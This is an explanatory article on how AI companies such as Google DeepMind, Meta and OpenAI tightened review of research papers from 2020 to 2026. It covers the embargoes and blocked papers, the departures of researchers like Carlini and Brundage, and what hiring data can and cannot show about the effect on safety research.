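# Stricter review of research papers at AI companies, and its effect on shared safety research

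## How AI companies published research before 2025, and why they hold papers back

Companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI employ scientists who study artificial intelligence. For most of the past two decades, those scientists published much of what they found at the same conferences and in the same online archives as university researchers. Some of this work is capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, and some is safety research, which aims to find, understand or prevent harmful behaviour in AI systems, including security flaws. Researchers need their employer's approval to release either kind of paper, a step called publication review. From about 2023, Google in particular made approval harder to get. It is much less clear how far review has tightened across the industry, and how much of that tightening keeps safety findings from outside researchers who could use them.

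### Why companies publish at all

Recruitment explains much of why AI companies published discoveries they had paid for, even though rivals could use them. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and later its chief scientist, wrote in an email to Elon Musk, quoted by VentureBeat, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) made the email public during a lawsuit by Musk, but the main text of its post cut the sentence off just before the words about recruiting.

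*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how AI labs and older fields handle risky information, lists attracting investors among the commercial incentives to publish. It adds that publishing lets other researchers catch mistakes, reproduce results and advance the field faster. Safety work benefits too, because outsiders who know how a system works have a better chance of finding where it fails.

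Google had a large scientific reputation to protect. It contributed more to AI research conferences than any other institution, according to an analysis cited by VentureBeat (2020). In December 2020, some of the volunteers who review papers for those conferences began refusing to review Google's, in protest at the company's treatment of Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team whose paper it had blocked.

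A company that publishes also adds to a shared stock of ideas that it uses itself. In 2004 two Google engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, described MapReduce, the company's method for spreading one computation over thousands of machines. Donald MacKenzie, writing in the London Review of Books in 2025, still found it astonishing that Google gave this away. But a company can read everyone else's papers and publish none of its own, and if enough companies do this, fewer new ideas are shared. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks this has begun to happen. In a January 2026 interview for Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said a pullback in open research was one of the things slowing AI down, and added that slower might be better.

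### From draft to release

The most detailed picture of publication review in these years comes from Google. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin drew on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews for Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Three employees said that from June 2020 Google asked its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting research on any of several dozen "sensitive topics", including face analysis, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

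The draft then went through the standard review, in which company readers looked for trade secrets and similar problems and could ask for changes. A senior manager could step in again shortly before publication. Papers also go to a conference or journal, where outside reviewers judge whether the science is sound. Company reviewers may consider business interests as well as the science. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) explained that researchers routinely post papers in an open archive before any outsider has reviewed them. The company's approval is therefore often the only check before a paper becomes public.

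In practice, review was looser than the rules required. Dean, by then the head of AI at Google, said that teams had to allow two weeks for review. Google employees responded with data from the internal system showing that most approvals came right before the conference deadline and 41 percent came after it, according to Vice. Gebru's paper was approved in a day. When authors routinely break a rule, managers can use it to stop almost any paper they come to dislike.

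DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 but ran separately, had its own Institutional Review Committee. The committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations, according to DeepMind (2022).

### Competition, embarrassment and danger

Companies hold papers back mainly because a rival could use the result, because the result makes the company look bad, or because the knowledge itself is dangerous.

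Dean gave an example of the commercial motive in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. Google's engineers worked out how to take good photographs in very low light, put the technique into the Pixel phone, and published a paper on it after the phone was out. This kind of delay ends once the product is released.

A company worried about embarrassment may change a paper's wording instead of delaying its publication. In 2020 a senior Google manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, the software that picks what YouTube users see next, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", Dave and Dastin reported. The manager added that this did not mean hiding real challenges. But the draft had warned of disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization, while the published version said that such systems can promote accurate information,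 fairness and diversity of content. The researchers also removed every reference to Google products.

The clearest case of withholding research because it could be dangerous comes from outside the companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies how to make advanced AI do what people intend. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

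Soares (2018) argued for delaying publication, possibly for a very long time, because it is hard to foresee where an idea will lead. Some theory is like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. Other theory is like probability, which cannot sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to discovering the methods that can. A deep result about controlling AI might be of either kind, and its discoverers might not know which for years.

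Even at MIRI, fear was only one reason for withholding research. Soares also wrote that researchers thought more freely in private, that explaining work to outsiders took time away from doing it, and that half-formed ideas would help few people. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks too. It would make recruiting and fundraising harder, reduce outside feedback, and add the work of keeping secrets. Companies publish largely to avoid these same problems.

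A company's motives for holding back research are harder to judge than those of MIRI, which had no AI products to protect. Anthropic, which sells AI models, stated in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, as Wasil and colleagues note. That may well be the true reason, but a firm that cared only about its market share would have done the same. DeepMind once published research despite concern about its dangers. Its ethics board discussed whether to release Chinchilla, a 2022 study showing how to get a more capable model from the same computing power. DeepMind released it partly because others already knew of the effect, as Hassabis explained in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023).

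A single paper can raise all of these worries. In late 2020 Google researchers showed that an AI system can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from the material used to build it, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Such a finding embarrasses any company that builds these systems and may expose it to lawsuits. It could also help attackers extract private information, and rivals could learn how to stop their own models leaking. By Dave and Dastin's account, the authors and their reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and the authors cut a passage on possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law before the paper came out. The cut suggests that Google was worried about legal risk, and outsiders know of it only because someone familiar with the draft talked to Reuters. If Google had refused the paper outright and cited the privacy of the people in the data, outsiders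 could not have told whether its motive was privacy or legal risk.

Gebru's paper on the harms of large language models led to a dispute over why Google objected to it. Dean told colleagues that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that many people in AI ethics argued Google objected because the findings were inconvenient for a core line of its research. The two sides also disagree on whether Gebru resigned or Google fired her. A company can cite poor quality to stop any paper, and outsiders usually can't check that claim because they haven't seen the draft.

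### From the transformer to early 2025

In 2017, researchers at Google, including Noam Shazeer, published the transformer, a neural network design that can relate each word in a text directly to the words around it. OpenAI built its GPT models on the design, and most of the industry eventually adopted it too. When Patel asked in 2025 whether Google should have kept it secret, Shazeer answered that the company had probably needed to see what others did with it to understand how big the opportunity was, and that the total gains from AI were far from fixed.

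In a 2016 email reprinted by Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever said he expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He worried that full openness would help someone unscrupulous, with a great deal of hardware, to build an unsafe system. OpenAI likewise forecast in its charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing, as Axios noted in 2018.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave Google a pressing commercial reason to reconsider publishing its research openly. In January 2023 Hassabis complained to Time about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read published work without adding to it, and suggested that open publication might have to end. A month later Dean told Google's research division that it would share papers only after the work had gone into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The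 Washington Post reported this in May 2023, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Under the rule they described, a paper had to wait until the work was in a product, rather than for a fixed period as under an embargo, so work that never reached a product might never be published.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a paper, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that left out what a researcher would need to repeat the work. The report gives exam results, including a score around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. It also explains how OpenAI predicted some of the model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less, and it has a long supplement on risks. OpenAI disclosed little about the model itself except that it was a transformer-style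 system, trained on public and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. The company withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, how the dataset was built and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each of those reasons. It planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on balancing those reasons against the scientific value of openness. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake because AI would one day be extremely powerful. "Flat out, we were wrong," he said (quoted in Fortune, 2023). In the same interview, he spoke of how competitive the field had become. The choice of what to leave out doesn't show which reason mattered more, because the architecture and training method are the details a competitor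 would most want, and a reckless developer would want them too.

On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team inside Google Research, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Google DeepMind (2023) presented the merger as a way to safely build more capable systems faster. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called it Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Shazeer told Patel that each researcher at Brain had one credit of computing power and could pool it with colleagues, whereas work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, had mostly been directed from the top down. Shazeer was talking about chips, not papers, but people who work on a shared product under direction probably have less work of their own to publish.

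Early in 2025, company leaders were fairly relaxed in public about how much research they published. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and favoured the idea of publishing more of its research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) placed the remark in the context of the shock that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just given the American industry. At Google, Shazeer told Patel that "we do publish a little less" these days. Dean said that Google decided case by case whether to keep a technique unpublished because it was critical, describe it in outline once it was in a product, or publish it openly to advance the field. Dean, a senior figure, thus confirmed on the record that Google kept some research to itself, though the policy he described was milder than the one the Washington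 Post's sources had heard him announce. In April 2025 the Financial Times published *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research to give Google an edge* (2025), in which seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described a tougher vetting process.

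## What staff told reporters about new rules at Google DeepMind and Meta

The Financial Times article of 1 April 2025 attributed several claims about Google DeepMind to different people. The seven scientists made the broadest claim, that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, and that the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI. This summary of their account comes from The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

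DeepMind acknowledged a new policy but insisted that it still shared a lot of research, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The existence of new rules is the best-established part of the story, since a company has little reason to admit to a policy it doesn't have, but staff and the company disagree about what the rules do.

### The embargo and the extra approvals

The most concrete change was a six-month embargo on papers that DeepMind considered "strategic", a label for work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) that rivals might find useful. Accounts differ on how strict it was. Márquez, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, says every paper with the label had to wait six months. ITdaily reports that managers held papers for up to six months. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, says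 the embargo covered only some of the sensitive papers.

It isn't public who applies the "strategic" label or how they decide. That is awkward for safety research, because much of it studies the generative models that the company sells. A method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts makes it both safer and a better product, so a manager could reasonably call a paper on that method strategic. Six months is also a long delay for such work, because by the time a comparison of two chatbots comes out, both companies may have replaced the models in it.

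Researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). This may affect more papers than the embargo does, because each additional approval is another point where a paper can stall without anyone formally rejecting it.

Three former DeepMind scientists also told the Financial Times, in the same article, that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed Gemini to be weaker than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A written policy could confirm the embargo, but staff have to infer managers' reluctance from refusals, delays and remarks. Former staff can also speak only about the period before they left.

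### Two blocked papers

The Financial Times' sources said that DeepMind had stopped two papers altogether. One compared Gemini unfavorably with a competitor, and the other described exploitable flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions both kinds of work. According to ITdaily, staff said DeepMind refused the second paper because it did not want to appear "hostile".

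Embarrassment is the best explanation for the refusal to publish the Gemini paper. OpenAI would have learned little from reading that its own model did better, but a customer choosing between the two models might have learned a lot. Danger doesn't explain the refusal unless the paper also included ways to exploit the weaknesses it found. If the comparison covered safety as well as ability, the refusal also hurt anyone trying to judge how safe Gemini was.

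The ChatGPT paper is harder to classify, because Google gave up an advantage over a competitor by holding it back. Google reportedly worried about how it would look, and perhaps that OpenAI would respond with a paper on Gemini's flaws. This was again a concern about reputation, but this time it kept a security finding from people who could have used it, since researchers who protect similar systems often learn from flaws in someone else's.

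Delaying such a paper can be reasonable, since attackers might use the flaws before OpenAI has fixed them. Responsible disclosure is meant to prevent this. Researchers tell the system's owner what they have found, allow time for a repair, and then publish. DeepMind's side told the Financial Times that the lab follows this practice with security flaws.

The authors may have thought the paper was blocked when their managers thought it was only delayed. But responsible disclosure ends in publication, while a fear of seeming hostile would still be a reason to hold the paper back after the flaws were fixed. To choose between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know whether anyone told OpenAI about the flaws and whether the paper ever came out.

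### Careers, products and the company's reply

Scientists build their reputations and get jobs largely through published work. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", ITdaily reports. A former researcher, quoted by Márquez, complained that the company now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out" for the public good. ITdaily traces this shift to the 2023 merger with Google Brain, and says that teams working on commercial Gemini products have more access to resources than research teams do.

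A current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google's rivals built on that paper, so it is an obvious example of one a company might regret publishing. The remark is one employee's guess about what managers would do in a hypothetical case, but such expectations could affect which projects people bother to start.

DeepMind responded that it publishes hundreds of papers a year and remains committed to publishing. According to Nolan, it said that it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. The number of papers shows that the lab has not gone silent, but it is much weaker evidence against the charge that staff made. A company could publish hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and mathematics while holding back a few dozen on its most important models, and the total would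 barely change.

The company also argued that the new rules let researchers know early what they would be able to release, according to *Shifting Tides*, a post on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us. This is a real benefit, since nobody wants to spend a year on a paper and then find that it can't come out. But it also means that some papers are never written. A researcher who learns at the start that managers won't approve a study will probably work on something else, leaving no blocked draft to complain about.

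Some outside critics went further than the evidence supported. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind let scientists everywhere use it. But the reported embargo was aimed at generative AI that rivals such as OpenAI could copy, and Abildgaard had no inside knowledge of how the lab would treat a discovery in biology.

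### Meta's extra review

In October 2025, Huang and Weinberg reported in The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* that work from Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) would now have to pass an additional review before publication. Since 2013, FAIR had worked much like a university department, publishing papers and giving away software such as PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks.

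Two people familiar with the matter told reporters about Meta's rule. Six said that members of FAIR saw it as a new limit on a freedom they had previously had. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes the report of the rule itself to all six, which makes it look better sourced than it was. Two sources who agree are still decent evidence for a simple fact like this one. The rule bothered Yann LeCun, FAIR's cofounder, enough that he talked of quitting as its chief scientist.

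Meta also pressed its researchers to do different work when it introduced the review. It wanted FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors, The Information reported. Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta’s AI teams* says this came after Meta's language model, Llama 4, did poorly and Mark Zuckerberg hired researchers from rival companies for a new "superintelligence" team.

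heise's *FAIR* reports that a Meta spokesperson called research a main pillar of the new organization and denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing. The denial is consistent with what the staff said, since an extra review can slow a paper down, or lead its authors to cut the interesting part, without preventing publication. The complaint is also weak evidence of suppression. heise, The Decoder and Sherwood News all describe another layer of approval, but none of them gives a fixed delay or an example of a paper that Meta stopped.

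The rule's effect would be difficult to measure from FAIR's output. Former employees were saying earlier in 2025 that the lab was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, according to Fortune (2025). If FAIR publishes fewer papers after that, the cuts and the shift to products could explain the fall even if the review had no effect.

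### DeepMind after the report

In January 2026 Hassabis confirmed on the record the general shift toward less openness, but not the particular rules. He told Semafor there was "so much commercial pressure" that some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable.

Staff at the top labs often tell Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, that secrecy makes little difference, because people change companies so fast that the research might as well be public. If they are right, the embargo protects Google less than its managers hope. It also most affects people it wasn't aimed at, such as university groups studying the safety of language models. OpenAI can hire a DeepMind scientist and learn what that person knows, but those groups usually can't afford to.

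Hassabis has since given up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and become its chairman, a change Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In a memo quoted by 9to5Google (2026), Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of "Gemini model development, Frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams".

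One executive is therefore responsible for both the research and Gemini, and a rival might improve its own product by reading that research. That could make strategic papers harder to release. But Hassabis had also been responsible for Gemini, and the tougher rules date from his tenure.

In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

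The Financial Times, drawing on 12 people who know the company, reported that Hassabis's decision to make AlphaFold freely available had caused tension inside Google because the project had cost a great deal and earned little. Some staff feared that the research culture Hassabis had defended was coming to an end. This account of the FT's reporting comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *外媒：谷歌人事大调整旨在权力转移 AI控制权交还创始人布林* (2026). It gives some later support to Abildgaard's worry, since the people who disliked giving AlphaFold away now seem to have more influence. It is still not publicly known who makes the final decision on a paper at DeepMind, or whether the six-month embargo remains in force.

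Later in August, Google made a second change, which bears more directly on safety. The company was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, closer to the staff who handle lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. The move could limit safety research before any paper reaches publication review, because a team that depends on the policy department may look less hard for flaws that would embarrass the company.

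### How far the testimony reaches

DeepMind staff have legal reasons to be careful about what they tell reporters. In November 2026 some of them protested against non-disparagement clauses, contract terms that forbid employees to criticise their employer. Theirs last for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it does not apply the clauses to former employees and had already changed new hires' contracts, but the researchers wanted it to change the old agreements too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration over the clauses at DeepMind in London.

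Such clauses help explain why nearly everyone in these stories is anonymous, and they probably keep some critics from speaking at all. But the stories are also biased toward complaints, because people whose papers went through without trouble have little reason to call a journalist, and several of those who spoke in 2026 did so during a dispute over military contracts and a union. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

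Staff can reliably report whether they need more signatures than they used to, and how it feels when a manager turns down a finished paper. They can't say how many papers the rules have stopped across a lab of thousands, or what share of those dealt with safety, because each of them sees little beyond their own projects and those of close colleagues. Outside readers can't count them either, because a blocked paper never appears and an embargoed one looks like any other once it does. The Financial Times' sources described two blocked papers. Only one was clearly about security, and it dealt with flaws in ChatGPT, another company's product.

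## What researchers who left have said, and what hiring data show

People who have left a company can complain under their own names, which almost none of the staff who spoke to reporters did. Reporters have linked several departures from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta to limits on publishing, though the limits mattered far more in some cases than in others.

### Carlini and security research at DeepMind

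Nicholas Carlini studies how attackers can make AI systems misbehave or give up private data. On 5 March 2025, after seven years at Google, he announced that he was moving to Anthropic for a year because of trouble with publishing. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years. He blamed the leadership of DeepMind, which had absorbed his old team, Google Brain, but praised the managers he dealt with day to day.

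The post came out 27 days before the Financial Times report, so Carlini wasn't repeating its reporting. The two accounts may still overlap, because Carlini could have been one of the former DeepMind scientists among the newspaper's unnamed sources. He described a more gradual change than a new rule, and he didn't mention an embargo.

Carlini believes that research on security flaws should be "open by default", because the field knows too little for any one organization to work everything out alone. He also wants scientific papers to be free of publicity language and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He wrote that DeepMind's leaders shared neither belief. His complaint about hedging resembles the instruction to "strike a positive tone" that Google managers gave in 2020, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from worries about law and image rather than rivals.

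Carlini admitted that, from outside, he might seem to have been publishing without trouble. He said he had managed it only because he was willing "to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". A junior researcher may quietly drop a paper that a famous scientist with other job offers could push past reluctant managers.

He gave his colleagues a longer document with specific complaints but kept those out of the public post, saying he saw no compelling public interest in them. Outsiders therefore don't know which papers ran into trouble, for how long, or whether reviewers sometimes had a good reason for delay, such as a flaw that nobody had fixed yet. His account is still the best evidence from any departure that stricter review affected safety research, because he is a named specialist describing his own papers.

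Carlini expected Anthropic to treat security work differently. As he understood it, the company doesn't publish how it trains its best models or designs its products, but it does publish safety research because it thinks safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He had talked with people there for more than twenty hours, from the cofounders to junior researchers. But the company was trying to recruit him, and he acknowledged that he had received special assurances that others might not get. He also hadn't yet tried to publish anything embarrassing about an Anthropic model.

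Carlini's main reason for choosing Anthropic, ahead of freedom to publish, was to influence large models before their release, which is hard to do from outside a company that trains them. He had also considered a university post and had potential funders for a new security nonprofit.

### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The report's opening, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, cites four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said this caution had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team.

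Sources told WIRED that Tom Cunningham, an economist, quit in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. They said his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Cunningham declined to comment.

The charge grew harsher as other outlets repeated it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes Cunningham as writing that the team was "pretty much functioning" as an advocacy arm. The milder complaint of a tension between two roles fits better with what is known of Cunningham's own work. He co-wrote research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the nonprofit where he now works on ways to measure what AI models can do.

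After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the concerns in an internal Slack message that WIRED obtained. Kwon wrote that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". But he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and to "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. Kwon's position would allow a paper that forecast job losses and proposed a remedy. It is less clear whether it would allow a paper that found the losses but had no remedy to offer, which is common in economics.

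OpenAI denied that it had suppressed anything. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports this reply. It also reports that critics cited a finding that OpenAI's AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day as an example of the good news the company prefers to share. Neither is strong evidence about whether OpenAI suppressed research, because a growing team can also become more cautious about unfavorable findings, and publishing a favorable finding doesn't show that anyone withheld an unfavorable one.

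According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control. The economists therefore work under the executive with the most reason to care how their results look in Washington. This reporting line doesn't show that Lehane interfered with any of them.

OpenAI's alleged motive was to protect its reputation. An estimate of how many clerks AI will replace wouldn't help a rival build a better model, but a legislator could use it to argue for a new tax or law. Talking about job losses can also draw political criticism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned repeatedly that AI could automate much white-collar work, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it, according to eWeek. The dispute at OpenAI is decent evidence that a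 company may hesitate to publish unwelcome findings. It is weaker evidence about safety research, because the papers in question were about the labour market, not harmful behaviour in AI systems.

### Brundage and LeCun

A year before Cunningham left, OpenAI's economists belonged to a larger group under Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Brundage resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he wanted time and freedom to study more topics, wanted to be less biased, and had already done much of what he set out to do at the company. He found it hard to say which of these reasons mattered most.

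Brundage's complaint about publishing belongs to the first of those reasons. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from different angles, that he couldn't easily publish on everything he cared about, and that "for me the constraints have become too much". His complaint is credible because he understood the purpose of the rules. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy.

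But Brundage's job was unusual. He wanted to tell governments how to regulate companies like OpenAI, and almost any employer would want a say in that. He thought policy research was more likely than safety and security research to benefit from being done outside the companies. So his experience isn't good evidence of how a company would treat a scientist who has found a flaw in a model.

Brundage may have had other reasons for leaving too. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, pointed out that his role had narrowed over the years and that he was losing the economists to Chatterji. Meyer suggested the latter might have finally prompted him to leave, but this is a guess, as Brundage hadn't answered questions for the article. He and OpenAI parted politely, and the company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He hesitated to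 accept because the help might compromise his independence. Gizmodo's later account gives the publishing limits as the reason he left and omits the rest.

Yann LeCun's departure from Meta has the weakest link to publishing. Meta's extra review had bothered him, and in September 2025 he considered stepping down, but The Decoder reports that this was partly because Meta had chosen Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of its new superintelligence labs. On 19 November LeCun told colleagues in a memo that he would leave at the end of the year and start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

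LeCun wanted to build "world models", systems that learn from video and spatial data how the physical world behaves. According to Fortune, he has said they may take about a decade to mature. Meanwhile, Meta was spending heavily on hiring to catch up on language models, which LeCun considers the wrong path. He would have had good reason to leave even if FAIR had kept its old freedom to publish.

LeCun's public explanation for leaving was that an independent company could apply the technology in areas outside Meta's main business, and he expected Meta to be a partner, The Decoder reported. He was blunter in a Financial Times interview, summarized in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, where he admitted that the test results Meta published for its Llama 4 model had been misleading.

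### What the hiring data can show

Individual stories can't show whether many researchers are leaving or only a few well-known ones. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical talent, tried to measure this in August 2026. It used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan, who reported the results, warns that the method may undercount people in these jobs.

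In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 such people joined DeepMind for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about 2 to 1. For 2025, Zeki put the ratio at 3 to 1 for Meta, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 22 to 1 for Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the past twelve months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. That is plausible, since scientists had chosen DeepMind partly for its research culture. But the ratio of hires to departures can also fall because a lab is hiring more slowly. If 5 of every 100 employees leave each year, a lab that hires 60 people for every 100 it already has will show a ratio of 12 to 1. If it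 later hires only 10 per 100 and the same share of employees leave, the ratio drops to 2 to 1. DeepMind was already a large lab in 2023, and Nolan's article doesn't give the share of its staff who leave each year.

Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, at the start of the first quarter in the comparison, when the ratio was 12 to 1. If Zeki counted people from Brain as new arrivals, the merger would have inflated the ratio, and the article doesn't explain how Zeki treated them. Dean had also reportedly told Google's researchers in February 2023 to hold papers until the work was in a product, so the published comparison has no period from before Google began to tighten its rules.

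The hiring data also doesn't show what happened around the time of the embargo, because the two ratios are more than three years apart and the Financial Times report falls between them. Quarterly figures might show whether departures sped up in 2025, but even those would be imprecise because DeepMind uses non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a while after they quit. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes how some senior researchers must spend a full year on paid leave. Someone who resigned over the embargo in April 2025 might therefore not have joined a competitor until the following spring.

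The publishing explanation fits poorly with where people went. More than a third of the past year's leavers joined Meta or OpenAI, which have faced similar complaints about publishing. Anthropic publishes little about how to make models more capable, so a capabilities researcher who moved there would gain little freedom to publish, though a safety researcher might gain a lot if Carlini was right about the company. Zeki's published figures don't separate the two groups. They also don't show how many people went to universities, the obvious destination for someone who mainly wants to publish.

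Departures by specialty fit the explanation better. Specialists in large language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 percent of those who left DeepMind in the past year, but only 15.6 percent of those who joined. The lab shifted toward robotics and machine learning for science. Embargoes on generative AI papers would produce roughly this pattern, but so would higher pay offers from rivals, because they most want to hire language-model specialists.

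Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people had left because of a mix of large cash offers, shares in competitors that hadn't yet gone public, low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The shift to products is hard to separate from the publication rules, because a company that wants research to improve Gemini has a reason both to direct the work and to keep it secret.

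People also left for other reasons at the start of Zeki's data series. Arthur Mensch, who left to help found the French AI company Mistral, told Sifted that DeepMind was "not innovative enough". Another former researcher, who also left to start a company, wanted to release products and get feedback faster than a big listed firm would allow. Both complained that Google moved too slowly, and neither mentioned its publishing rules.

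The most prominent exits came in the summer of 2026, after Google had lost ground to its rivals. In June, Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3 model had beaten the competition in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models no longer matched the best American ones on tests of intelligence and coding. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late.

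Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out that departures can cause more departures. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him to Anthropic. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left. DeepMind had already moved most of the original authors to other projects in the year before July 2026. Their work was in biology, so an embargo on generative AI papers is unlikely to explain these departures.

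Publication rules may well have pushed some people out of DeepMind, and Carlini is a clear example. The hiring data don't show how many others left for this reason, and pay, shares and the shift to products would probably have produced similar numbers without the rules.

### Contracts that discourage criticism

DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clauses bind former as well as current staff. Wilkins recounts that two employees told the Washington Post in November 2026 about a group where dozens of colleagues discussed the clause, some comparing it to Orwell's *1984*. The protest grew out of the resignations of two DeepMind researchers in October over Google's military work, after which British colleagues checked their own contracts for the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

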